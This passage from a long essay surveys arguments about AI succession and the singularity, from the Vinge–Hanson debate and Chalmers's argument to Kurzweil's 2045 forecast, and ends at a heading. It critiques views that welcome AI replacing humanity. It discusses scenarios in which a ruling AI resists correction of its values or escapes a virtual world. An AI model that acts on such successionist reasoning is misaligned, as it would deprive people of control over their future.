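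Sutton also objects to attempts to control AI. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, he groups proposals to pause AI, or to align it with people's goals, with efforts to control what people say. He would rather have people and machines with different goals cooperate for mutual benefit. That works when each side has something the other needs, but on the endpoint reading, people will no longer have anything machines need.

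Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has a podcast, *The Trajectory*, about how to "define and create a worthy successor". By this he means an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that at a symposium in New York in September 2025, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggested that we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and produce forms of value that people cannot imagine.

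Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, reaches a similar conclusion from physics. Its founding texts describe a tendency in the universe towards systems that capture and use energy better, and urge people to assist it by building advanced AI as fast as possible. Verdon has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Many people who adopted the label seem to have wanted mainly faster growth and less regulation. As an argument for replacing humans, e/acc has a well-known flaw, because a tendency in nature is not a reason to assist it, just as the body's tendency to decay is not a reason to give up medicine.

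Elon Musk, whose companies build AI and rockets, has moved towards the successionists, though how far is unclear. In 2014 he hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In autumn 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life on Earth* (2026) took this as an endorsement of replacement. The post does not mention what happens to people, and International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described him as still concerned about AI safety. On 1 December he said he wanted a future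 in which humanity and AI both thrive, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026).

Nobody seems to have good figures on how many AI developers agree with any of this. Vox reported that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium, and concluded that the view is not fringe. *Alignment and Succession* (2026), a critical essay from the blog No Set Gauge, describes successionists as still few but increasingly influential. Attendance at an invitation-only event is weak evidence of belief, and one of the speakers, former congressman Brad Carson, went there to disagree.

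People who expect AI to take over can also seem to support it when they are only resigned to it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently but says "it's not my preferred outcome". Some people reject AI successors but want successors of another kind. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label "AI successionism" lets these people escape notice, even though they too expect our species to be replaced, in their case by transformed versions of themselves.

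### Worthy by whose standard

Anyone who calls a successor worthy needs a standard of worth. If the standard is human values, a worthy successor must share enough of them, so successionists need the alignment research that some of them oppose. If the standard is independent of us, they return to Yudkowsky's 1998 premise and have to explain why the machine would meet it.

Faggella calls his standard "potentia". Shapiro, a former believer in replacement, tentatively interprets it as "the spark of life" in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). *Alignment and Succession* argues that every such word fails when someone tries to maximise it. For example, complexity, on one mathematical definition, is greatest in pure noise. In another example, a visitor to a forest is told that plastic plants and drones could supply more of the greenness and birdsong she likes. Her list of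 what she likes was never complete, so she could get more of everything on it and still lose the forest.

One reader replied that plastic would obviously make a worse forest, and described a better one, with enormous climbable trees, glowing mushrooms and no biting insects. He would be delighted if it existed somewhere, but would not want it to replace every forest on Earth. I think this reply refutes any claim that a successor could never be an improvement. It does not weaken the case against maximising a definition, and the reader's wish for variety is a reason to keep the old forests too.

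A post from Forethought makes a more modest form of the 1998 argument. It proposes handing moral decisions to philosophically reflective AIs, arguing that they are more likely than people to reach the right answers and less likely to commit moral catastrophes. The proposal assumes that developers could build AIs that reflect well, not that intelligence alone makes a mind good. Developers would still need some way to tell good reflection from persuasive reflection, and they would have to rely on human judgement, which is less reliable by the proposal's own account.

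A successor AI might also have mistaken values. Readers of *A Case Against Successionism for Galaxy Brain Gavin* argued over whether a ruling AI might get stuck and need people to free it. One suggested that the AI could keep some people as a source of fresh ideas without giving them any control. Another answered that if the AI's values were at fault, it might not want the fix, so people could apply it only if they still had power. Human societies have the same problem with rulers, which is one reason they hold elections. A successor would have to allow people a similar check on its power, which would make the succession incomplete.

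### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

According to Vox, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over. The philosopher Peter Singer had popularized the word in his arguments about animals. He held that pain matters equally regardless of the species that feels it.

If machines can suffer, this principle forbids cruelty to them. Page's larger conclusion does not follow, because the principle also protects people, and they can give newcomers' interests equal weight without having to make way for them. Similarly, a town that treats immigrants as equals has no duty to die out so that happier people can live there.

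The case for replacement also needs the premise that what matters is the total value in the universe, wherever it is. Faggella's image implies this premise, because a torch matters only for the flame it carries. Vox replies that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". But a conscious successor would be someone too, and its life would presumably be valuable to it. So the disagreement is about whether beings who do not exist yet have a claim to be created if that means replacing those who do.

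Most of us think a couple wrongs nobody by deciding not to have a child, which suggests that possible beings have no claim to be created. Opponents of succession can't use this reply so easily if they also say that human extinction would be terrible because it would prevent trillions of future lives. They already count possible lives, so they need another reason to leave out possible AI lives, such as doubt that those lives would be good or that the AIs would be conscious.

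*Alignment and Succession* instead defends a right to prefer one's own. "You're allowed to have goals just because you have them", it argues, without justifying them to the universe. A commenter objected that AI developers also have goals, and that AIs might too, and could want the whole universe. The essay's position answers this objection if the right covers keeping what one has but not taking what belongs to others. It then supports people who refuse to be replaced, but would not allow them to mistreat conscious machines that already exist.

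### Whether the successors would be conscious

The flame argument fails if the successors feel nothing. They might fill the galaxy with factories and telescopes, but none of it would be good or bad for anyone. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (Zvi, 2026) concludes that Musk would accept a future without people as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. Sutton's four steps do not mention consciousness.

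Moravec first argued at school that machines could be conscious. He imagined replacing the neurons in a brain one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, and asked at which point the humanness would disappear. No single replacement seems to make the difference. This is a fairly good reason to think a machine could be conscious if it reproduced what a brain does. The argument does not apply to a machine that works in some other way and merely produces similar conversation.

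Moravec told Platt that if a robot seems conscious and says it is, nobody could prove otherwise. That is a reason to be careful how we treat the robot, but it is far too weak a reason to let it replace us, because a system that learned to talk from human writing would talk about feelings whether or not it had any. If people wait and the machines turn out to be conscious, the succession is delayed, and people may meanwhile have treated the machines badly, which could be a serious wrong. Stepping aside for machines that feel nothing would be worse, because no one would be left to notice the mistake.

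Consciousness would not be enough anyway. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom could be fully conscious for billions of years.

### Whether living people must consent

Platt asked Moravec about the rights of people who did not want this. "They'll get used to it," Moravec answered, and compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. He then gave a better answer, saying that the market would offer progress rather than impose it. People would choose whether to buy a robot that cleans, then one that learns, then one that seems to love them.

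People could freely choose every robot they buy, but the last step, in which machines take the Earth, is not a purchase. In Moravec's own story, those machines descend from the equipment of a bankrupt company, and nobody chose to release them. A person who never bought a robot would lose the planet along with everyone else.

Sutton has a similar problem. He told Patel that it was very important for change to be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". But he had also said that succession was inevitable, which would mean it will happen whether or not people agree to it. He might mean that people should have a say in how the change happens, which would have some value but is less than consent.

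He also pointed out that most people already have no influence over nuclear weapons or even their own governments. This is largely true, but those who complain usually want more influence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who thinks human control is essential, said in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* that some people would prefer a planet of intelligent machines, and that "we could take a vote on that".

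A stronger reply, in Forethought's post, is that leaving humans in charge disenfranchises far more beings, and more seriously, once we count everyone who might exist. Future people have never had a vote, and present voters often neglect them. But it is strange to protect those who have no say by taking it away from the living, who are the only ones who can currently object.

The consent objection has a limit. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* imagines a person of the future who finds an AI so wise and kind that he would rather have it as his heir than have children. If everyone freely felt the same, humanity would end without anyone's rights being violated. Manipulation would be a worry, since a machine that people love could easily influence what they want. In practice some people would surely refuse, and a succession that respected their refusal would leave a human population with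 enough land and power to go on living.

### Whether the comparison with children holds

Nearly all of these arguments rely on the comparison with children for moral support, since parents accept that their children will outlive them and take their place. The economist Robin Hanson takes the comparison furthest in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he likens AIs to the people who may one day live in space. He argues that before any such people exist, evolution gives us no general reason to favour descendants on Earth over descendants in space. AIs, in his view, are also descendants, and they will spread through the range of possible minds.

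But space colonists would be our biological descendants. AIs descend from us only in the sense that we build them, unless we count culture as ancestry, which is the point in dispute. Hanson's argument also concerns two future groups, while a parent in 2026 has to weigh a possible machine against a daughter who is already at school.

Genes can't fully explain parents' love for their children, because people love adopted children just as much. MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) argues that this love is a deep impulse, "messy, hormonal, and very much organic", and not a conclusion from principles. If so, we can't simply decide to feel it for machines. Sutton disagrees, and told Patel that it feels to him like a choice whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them.

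Patel granted the kinship but replied that it settles very little. Nobody would hand power to a future generation of Nazis merely because they were human, he said. Parents don't dictate their children's careers, but they try to give them good values before the children get any power. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but said that people still manage to raise honest children.

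A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* raises an objection that the critics will find harder to meet. He feels no closer to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of machines, because he expects neither to share his values. He may be right about the distant humans, since we would probably find them bizarre, as a medieval monk would find us. But over those ten thousand years, some four hundred generations would each raise the next, argue with it and grow old beside it, and none would have to die early to make room. Moravec's machines would arrive within a single human lifetime and take the planet from people still living on it.

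## 1998 to 2012: what lies beyond the singularity, and where people would stand

Moravec, Sutton and Faggella all make claims about minds far beyond ours. If Vinge meant literally that nobody can see past the singularity, and was right, then neither they nor their critics have grounds for claims about such minds.

### One word for several claims

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) explains that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly, so he invited 34 people who thought about the future to comment on Vinge's version alone. Thirteen commented, including Hanson. Vinge replied to each, and for two weeks in September anyone could join in on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits with technology. Hanson had also invited Good and Moravec, but neither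 sent a comment.

The thirteen commentators were fairly friendly to Vinge. He remarked that his critics usually doubted that anyone could build a machine with human abilities. Most of these commentators accepted that it was possible but objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Bostrom found three separate claims in the word "singularity": that technical progress will become extremely fast (verticality), that someone will create superhuman AI (superintelligence), and that there is a point beyond which people can foresee almost nothing (unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three. But the first two could be true even if people foresaw the results fairly well, and Bostrom thought that whether to call that a singularity was only a question of words.

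Bostrom disliked the third claim most. In its strong form, it means that nobody can know anything about life after the singularity, so nobody could tell which present actions would make that life better. He concluded that people would then have no reason to try to influence it. They might still have a reason to delay the singularity, since those who like their lives know what they would be giving up. But anyone who tries to choose the goals of the first superintelligence has rejected the strong form of the threshold reading.

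Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and that if several of them competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour. The first prediction seems reasonable, because more matter and energy would help with almost any goal. He also thought people could predict much of the future from the values of the superintelligence's builders, since it would share those values unless the builders made a serious mistake. That now looks optimistic, given Yudkowsky and Soares's point that training can leave a system with preferences nobody chose. Bostrom admitted that someone could know the machine's goal without knowing which arrangement of the universe would best achieve it.

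The Australian writer Damien Broderick reported a different division by Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who also took part. In Sandberg's "Transcension", people turn into something completely different and unknowable. The "Inflexion Point" is the moment when progress is fastest and starts to slow down. The "Wall", or prediction horizon, is the date after which things become too strange to predict or understand.

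The Wall is the same idea as the threshold reading, and the Transcension combines it with the goal reading. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of the three ideas because it encourages people to treat the singularity as destiny and to answer every question about it by saying that nobody can know, much as some believers answer questions with the will of God.

### Whether progress would run away

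Hanson thought that Vinge's forecast of runaway progress depended on an unstated assumption that each improvement in intelligence would be no harder than the last. For example, if an engineer could repeatedly make herself 1% smarter, and each improvement made her work 1% faster, then equally hard improvements would take less and less time. If the first took 100 days, infinitely many would fit into about twenty-eight years, and by then her intelligence would have passed every finite level.

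Suppose instead that each improvement is 1% harder than the one before. The extra difficulty cancels out her extra speed, so every improvement takes 100 days and she gets smarter at a steady exponential rate. If each one is 2% harder, each takes longer than the last, and her progress is nearly a straight line. With these invented figures, one percentage point of added difficulty is enough to turn an explosion into ordinary growth.

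Hanson expected the work to get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so later years of study add less. Factory workers get better at a job quickly and then slowly. Average IQ scores rose through the twentieth century, but the rise did not accelerate. Engineers had better computers every year to help design the next chips, but chips still improved at a roughly constant pace.

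The examples from schools and IQ tests are weak because students cannot redesign their own brains, while a machine might be able to redesign itself. Chips are a better comparison. Better chips helped people design still better ones, and the result was exponential growth without an explosion. But this loop was never complete, because people still supplied the ideas and did not get any faster. Researchers now argue about how strong such a loop could be when they estimate r, the returns to research effort.

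Yudkowsky had written an essay in which computers take over the design of computers, and each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the one before. Hanson objected that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown for decades without shortening the doubling time in proportion. In the list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was not plausible as written. He had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and he still expected the real process to be faster than anything in human experience.

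Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because he thought the obstacles lay largely outside the machine. Even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and organisations. It would have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to change what they make. Companies had used computers for decades before the benefits showed up in productivity figures, because they first had to reorganise their work.

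His argument is strongest for the early years. Companies adapted slowly to computers partly because their staff had to learn new ways of working, and a company staffed by machines would not have that problem. Vinge expected superhuman minds to build their own infrastructure soon and stop depending on ours. Still, even a ten-year surge would give people some time to notice and correct mistakes. Vinge agreed that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer", and he hoped for one.

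By the second week of September, Hanson thought timing was the main point still disputed. Most people would accept that our descendants might build superhuman minds, and a world we can hardly imagine, over the next billion years. Vinge expected something like that within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson took him to mean that progress speeds up when processors do, and gave two facts against this. Progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran at the same speed, and the enormous increase in computer speed over the past century had not had much effect on economic growth.

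The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers might have been too weak so far to have a large effect. If they kept improving, their total power would overtake that of all human brains within a few decades, and the effect might appear only then. Hanson answered that the economy might then double every two years, but he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge. An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about twenty-three years, so people would face more than ten times the usual pace of change, and many might be unable to keep up.

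### Whether people could understand superior minds

Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, while people can, and have concepts of language, logic and computation that apply to many kinds of mind. In July 1998, Hanson had already argued in *Incomprehensible Minds* that if a superintelligence were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, the sciences of mind must have failed terribly.

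Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made a similar argument by comparing minds to computers. A computer with more memory can solve larger problems than one with less, but the two differ only in degree, while a wristwatch is a different sort of thing. He saw no evidence that any mind could be to ours what a computer is to a wristwatch. He accepted, however, that beings who thought a thousand times faster than people might overwhelm us.

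Hanson and Sullivan may well be right about what people could understand with unlimited time and patient teachers, but human relevance depends on what people can understand before a decision takes effect. Sullivan mentioned that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. This causes little trouble because the engineers understand it together and can question one another. If most of the team were machines, the people on it would have to take much of the design on trust, even if they could follow any single part of it.

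Finney argued that people might successfully predict a few simple things about superhuman minds. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but its instinct to avoid large animals protects it from some people, and fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans. The weakness of the comparison is that the butterfly's instinct doesn't protect it from pesticides, or from builders who want its meadow for houses. Human rules of thumb would likewise cover only dangers that resemble old ones, and the worst dangers from a superintelligence might be new.

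The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Nobody could be sure beforehand that Bill Clinton would win the 1996 American election, but there was good reason to think it very likely. Physics and mathematics also rule out some futures. Even a superintelligence probably could not send signals faster than light, and some problems would take too long to solve on any computer we know how to describe.

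Nielsen also doubted that machines would take over everything people care about. He defined a dominant AI as one that seizes control of every area where people think it important to be in charge. He argued that a very intelligent being might not want that, just as the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. People and bacteria can each be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly do not compete for the same things.

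Feynman is an awkward example. He had no wish to govern anyone, but he helped build the first atomic bomb, which changed the decisions every later president had to make. People also readily kill bacteria in wounds and drinking water. Nielsen was right that superior intelligence does not automatically lead to rule, but machines with no interest in ruling could still leave people with much less control over their lives.

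Vinge found the comparison with bacteria interesting and suggested that superhuman minds might prefer to live somewhere else, perhaps on a neutron star. He worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might be left behind where we live.

### How far Vinge retreated

Vinge summarized his position in two claims: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result if technical progress continued for another few years, and such intelligence would then produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He added that he had never meant that anything would become infinite.

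His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He now imagined a superhuman mind whose conscious part might be no deeper than a person's. It would coordinate an enormous amount of work outside its awareness, so to us it might seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

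Hanson wrote that it was hard to object much to the new wording. Nine days later, after Vinge restated his two claims and said they did not restrict what the new world would be like, Hanson gave up on the focused debate he had wanted. He complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

This is a little unfair, because the mild claim could be false. Superhuman scientists might be superb teachers, and people might then understand new discoveries better than most of us understand quantum mechanics now. But the mild claim is about degrees of understanding, so it no longer supports the idea that we can't see past the singularity. It leaves room for reasonable forecasts about whether life would be good and whether people would keep any power. The philosopher Thorstad makes the same change in a 2024 definition, which describes the singularity as a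 fundamental break in history after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. On that definition, the break could be severe and we might still be able to see past it.

Another contributor, Michael Lorrey, thought nobody would ever reach the singularity, because it was "not a destination" but the limit of what a person can foresee. People who became more intelligent would see further, so the limit would keep moving ahead of them. He assured those who fell behind that there would always be "niches and reservations" for them.

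Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might well think of the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because a horizon suggests that the same person arrives on the other side. An embryo becomes a child, he wrote, but the change is too great to describe as crossing a horizon. His answer offers little to people who stay as they are, because their limit would not move and the world beyond it would increasingly belong to others.

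Vinge was less certain that the singularity would happen than his essay had suggested. He ranked a very rapid transition as the most probable outcome and no singularity at all as the second. In the second case, people would never learn to manage extremely complex software, and better hardware would bring smaller and smaller benefits. He would bet on that failure if engineers went on specifying exactly what their programs should do, but he would expect the singularity if, within ten or fifteen years, the most powerful systems were easier to describe in biological terms.

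The sign appeared roughly on time. Neural networks, which learn from examples and are loosely modelled on brains, began to displace other methods in 2012. This supports Vinge's judgement about software, but it is much weaker evidence for what he expected to follow.

### Which schools contradict each other

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains part of the confusion in the 1998 debate. For each of his three schools, he separated a core claim from a strong one. Someone can easily believe all three core claims: that technological change feeds on itself, that smarter minds would make the future much stranger, and that smarter minds could make still smarter ones.

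The strong claims contradict each other. His example of computer chips in 2099 showed that precise forecasts from smooth curves conflict with both other schools.

The event horizon and the explosion conflict, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. In the strong version of the explosion, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction. Forecasting this means predicting that minds smarter than ours will improve themselves until they approach physical limits. Nobody could know this if such minds were absolutely unpredictable.

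The event-horizon claim is the least convincing of the three. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, a person must play chess as well as Deep Blue does. But a beginner who knows that it is designed to win can predict that it will beat him. People might similarly foresee what a superintelligence will achieve without foreseeing how, if they know its goals.

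### Chalmers's argument

Most academic philosophers had ignored the subject until then. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, wanted to give them something precise to attack. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

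1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Conclusion: there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Chalmers chose long periods to make his premises easier to accept, and they do not exclude an early date, though the philosopher Jesse Prinz took them to mean that AI++ would not come in the lifetime of anyone alive. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it before about 2040.

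For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to imitate its workings closely, and that a close enough imitation would be AI. He judged intelligence by behaviour alone, so the premise does not require the imitation to be conscious. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. He later gave this second argument less weight. Anyone who can ask how easily intelligence evolves must come from a planet where it did evolve, so our own existence is poor evidence that it was easy.

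The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent results. Programming and learning methods usually are extendible. Having children is not, because getting better at conceiving them does not make them more intelligent. Copying a brain is not extendible either, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. Brain copying therefore gives little support to the second premise, although it is the best support for the first. Chalmers answered that copied brains could run faster or in large groups, and would help people find an extendible method.

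### Whether each machine can build a better one

The third premise restates Good's argument more carefully and requires what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and keep halving, no generation will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the starting point.

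Chalmers admitted that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he replied that small differences in intelligence can matter a lot among people. He argued that Alan Turing was not enormously more intelligent than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. But one brilliant man is not much evidence about a long series of machines. Turing also built on other mathematicians' work, and an equally talented person born in 1700 would not have designed a computer.

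The figures also depend on intelligence having a natural scale. Chalmers acknowledged that if the argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as one that counts every tenfold increase as a single step. He therefore restated the argument in terms of particular abilities. Better programmers might write programs that program better still, and so on, and other abilities might rise along with programming. He thought this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. An explosion in scientific ability without one in the ability to be happy would still be a singularity, but it would give little support to the view that the singularity is a goal to reach.

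The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the article in 2012. In his reply, which has the same main title, *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted about fifteen authors who endorsed the idea or discussed it sympathetically, three mild sceptics and about seven outright sceptics. He was disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest when he objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that McDermott had overlooked a definition in Chalmers's own argument, which requires every new machine to exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. This is logically correct, but it does not show that anyone could keep building such machines, which McDermott doubted and the proportionality thesis was supposed to establish.

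Chalmers added that speed and numbers might be enough without greater intelligence. He thought a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be as far above us as we are above dogs. But much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building factories and waiting for them to produce uranium and plutonium. A very fast mind might finish the physics in a second but would still have to wait for the uranium, as More had argued in 1998.

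Chalmers also repeated a parody of Good's argument he had heard from a teacher in Berkeley. Suppose we train a superteacher, who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, probably because a slightly better teacher does not reliably produce better teachers, and because pupils' brains limit what teaching can achieve. A defender of Good's argument has to show that designing machines is different. The limits of the brain are less of a problem for machines, since their designers can add hardware, but a slightly better machine might be no more reliable at producing better machines than a slightly better teacher is at producing better teachers.

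### What could stop it

Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might use law or force to prevent it. The other defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. His conclusion is therefore about what people and machines can do, and leaves open whether they will do it.

When David Chalmers discussed preventing the singularity with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try, because a foreign power might then reach it first. Vinge had made the same argument about competition. Both arguments are weak because they assume that the countries involved could not make an agreement and check that it was being kept.

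An AI+ might also choose not to create a more intelligent successor if it saw that doing so was not in its interests. Chalmers suggested that people could design early systems to be unwilling to create others, then study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next. He considered this far from foolproof. It would slow the explosion only if everyone capable of starting one did the same.

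### Four places for people

Chalmers saw four possibilities for people if the explosion happened: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He judged them mainly by how attractive they would be to us. Ranking them by the four kinds of human relevance gives a somewhat different order.

Human extinction would end people's control, paid work and search for knowledge. Lives already lived would still matter morally, but any purpose that depended on someone coming afterwards would be defeated. Chalmers called extinction obviously undesirable from a self-interested point of view. He allowed that there was a case for replacing people with other beings from a neutral point of view, at least for those who think the value of a life depends on intelligence and complexity. By that standard, however, a genius's life would be worth more than a child's, which most of us reject.

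In isolation, people and superintelligent machines live apart, perhaps with one group in a virtual world. Chalmers expected many people to dislike this because they would see it as hiding from progress elsewhere. But isolation preserves more human relevance than he suggested. People's lives would count as much as ever, and they would govern their own communities and need one another's work. They could still make discoveries that were new to them, although they might lose heart if they knew that machines elsewhere had made the same discoveries long before.

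The weak point is that a border between people and superintelligent machines would last only as long as the machines wanted it to. The people of North Sentinel Island, who have resisted contact, run their own affairs, but only for as long as India's government continues to protect them by forbidding outsiders to approach. Chalmers himself argued that people could not keep a superintelligence inside a virtual world, because it would almost certainly get out if it wanted to.

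Inferiority means that people share a world with machines that greatly surpass them. Chalmers thought this might be unworkable because the machines would be so much faster. He also thought it threatened "to greatly diminish the significance of our lives". Intellectual relevance would certainly suffer, since people could add little to what the machines knew. Economic relevance would depend on whether anyone still had a use for slower workers. Moral relevance need not suffer, because being less able than one's neighbours does not make a life count for less. Chalmers was more convincing when he said that some intellectual work might come to seem pointless, which would affect people's sense of purpose.

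Chalmers's description of inferiority also leaves out the outcome Good hoped for, in which people are far less intelligent than the machines but still give the orders. Chalmers did consider machines with no goals of their own, which would only answer questions or carry out tasks. He expected this arrangement to be unstable, because sooner or later someone would build machines with goals. He may have been right, but the arrangement belongs on the list because it would give people as they are now the most control.

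Chalmers preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He thought they would probably have to give up their biological brains eventually to keep up with the machines. If they survived the change as the same people, they could keep all four kinds of relevance and would be the machines' peers. Those who refused or could not afford it would face one of the other three outcomes, possibly inferiority, in a world that also contained superhuman people.

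In his 2012 commentary, Hanson proposed using legal contracts to protect people who remained inferior to machines. He compared the conflict between people and machines to the ordinary conflict between old and young, in which the older generation uses such contracts to pay the younger for its loyalty. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer such powerful machines, or that the machines would have much reason to obey human law, and mentioned what happened when indigenous societies met invaders.

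The comparison with old people has another problem. Young workers pay for other people's pensions partly because they expect to be old themselves, but no machine expects to become human. A machine might expect to become obsolete, though. If each generation of machines faced a more intelligent one, it would have some reason to uphold a rule that the strong respect their predecessors' property. This rule would protect people only if the machines counted them among those predecessors and the newest generation cared about a rule it was strong enough to break.

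## 1999 onwards: Kurzweil's date and the merger with machines

Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil had been predicting what Chalmers called integration, and he gave dates for it. He made his name inventing machines that read printed text aloud for blind people, and he now works at Google. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by holding a written conversation in which no one could tell it from a person. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the singularity would come in 2045.

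Good and Vinge had also named years, but neither was confident that people would enjoy what followed. Kurzweil presented the singularity as a goal that many of his readers could hope to reach in their lifetimes.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecasts rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is one example.

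Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, explain how Kurzweil accounts for the limit that every technology eventually reaches. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. By then another technology has begun to improve, as transistors did when vacuum tubes stopped improving. Together, the S-curves form one long exponential curve.

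In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) charts how much computing power a dollar could buy from 1939 to 2023. He found that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much in 2023 as in 2005, or a doubling every sixteen months.

No physical quantity can grow exponentially for ever. Tushnet (2026), in *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, quotes a calculation by the science writer Adam Becker that if energy use keeps growing at its present rate, in 3,700 years people will need the output of every star in the observable universe. A limit that distant has little bearing on 2045. Kurzweil agrees that computing has limits, which he calls "decidedly finite" in the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near*. The dispute is about whether engineers will keep finding successors to the chip in time. They have replaced one kind of computing hardware with another only four times,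 which is little evidence for a law.

Kurzweil also applies the law to the whole history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of human and machine intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the cosmos. This history is much weaker evidence than the price of a calculation, which anyone can measure. A chart of great events depends on which events its author thinks are great, and people know far more about recent ones.

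### Where 2045 comes from

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how he arrived at the year. With the multiplication filled in, the calculation goes like this:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing.
3. The computers made in one year will therefore perform 10²⁶ calculations per second.
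4. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶ (ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each).
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so one year's new computers will have a billion times the power of all human brains.

Kurzweil thought the change in the early 2030s, when the two totals are equal, would not yet be profound enough to count as the singularity. AI Impacts found no reason why a billionfold advantage should mark the event, or why equality would not already be disruptive. The calculation covers only hardware. Kurzweil argued separately that scientists would learn how the brain works in time to write the software.

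The fifth step requires price-performance to double about thirty times in some thirteen years, or once every five months. Kurzweil expected the doubling time to shrink, but his 2024 book reports sixteen months. At that rate, thirty doublings take forty years, and the same calculation gives a date around 2072. If we also count better algorithms and higher spending, the date is earlier. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year, which would allow a billionfold increase in nine years, by about 2041. The method can therefore give dates three decades apart, depending on what we count.

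### Why an exponential has no special date

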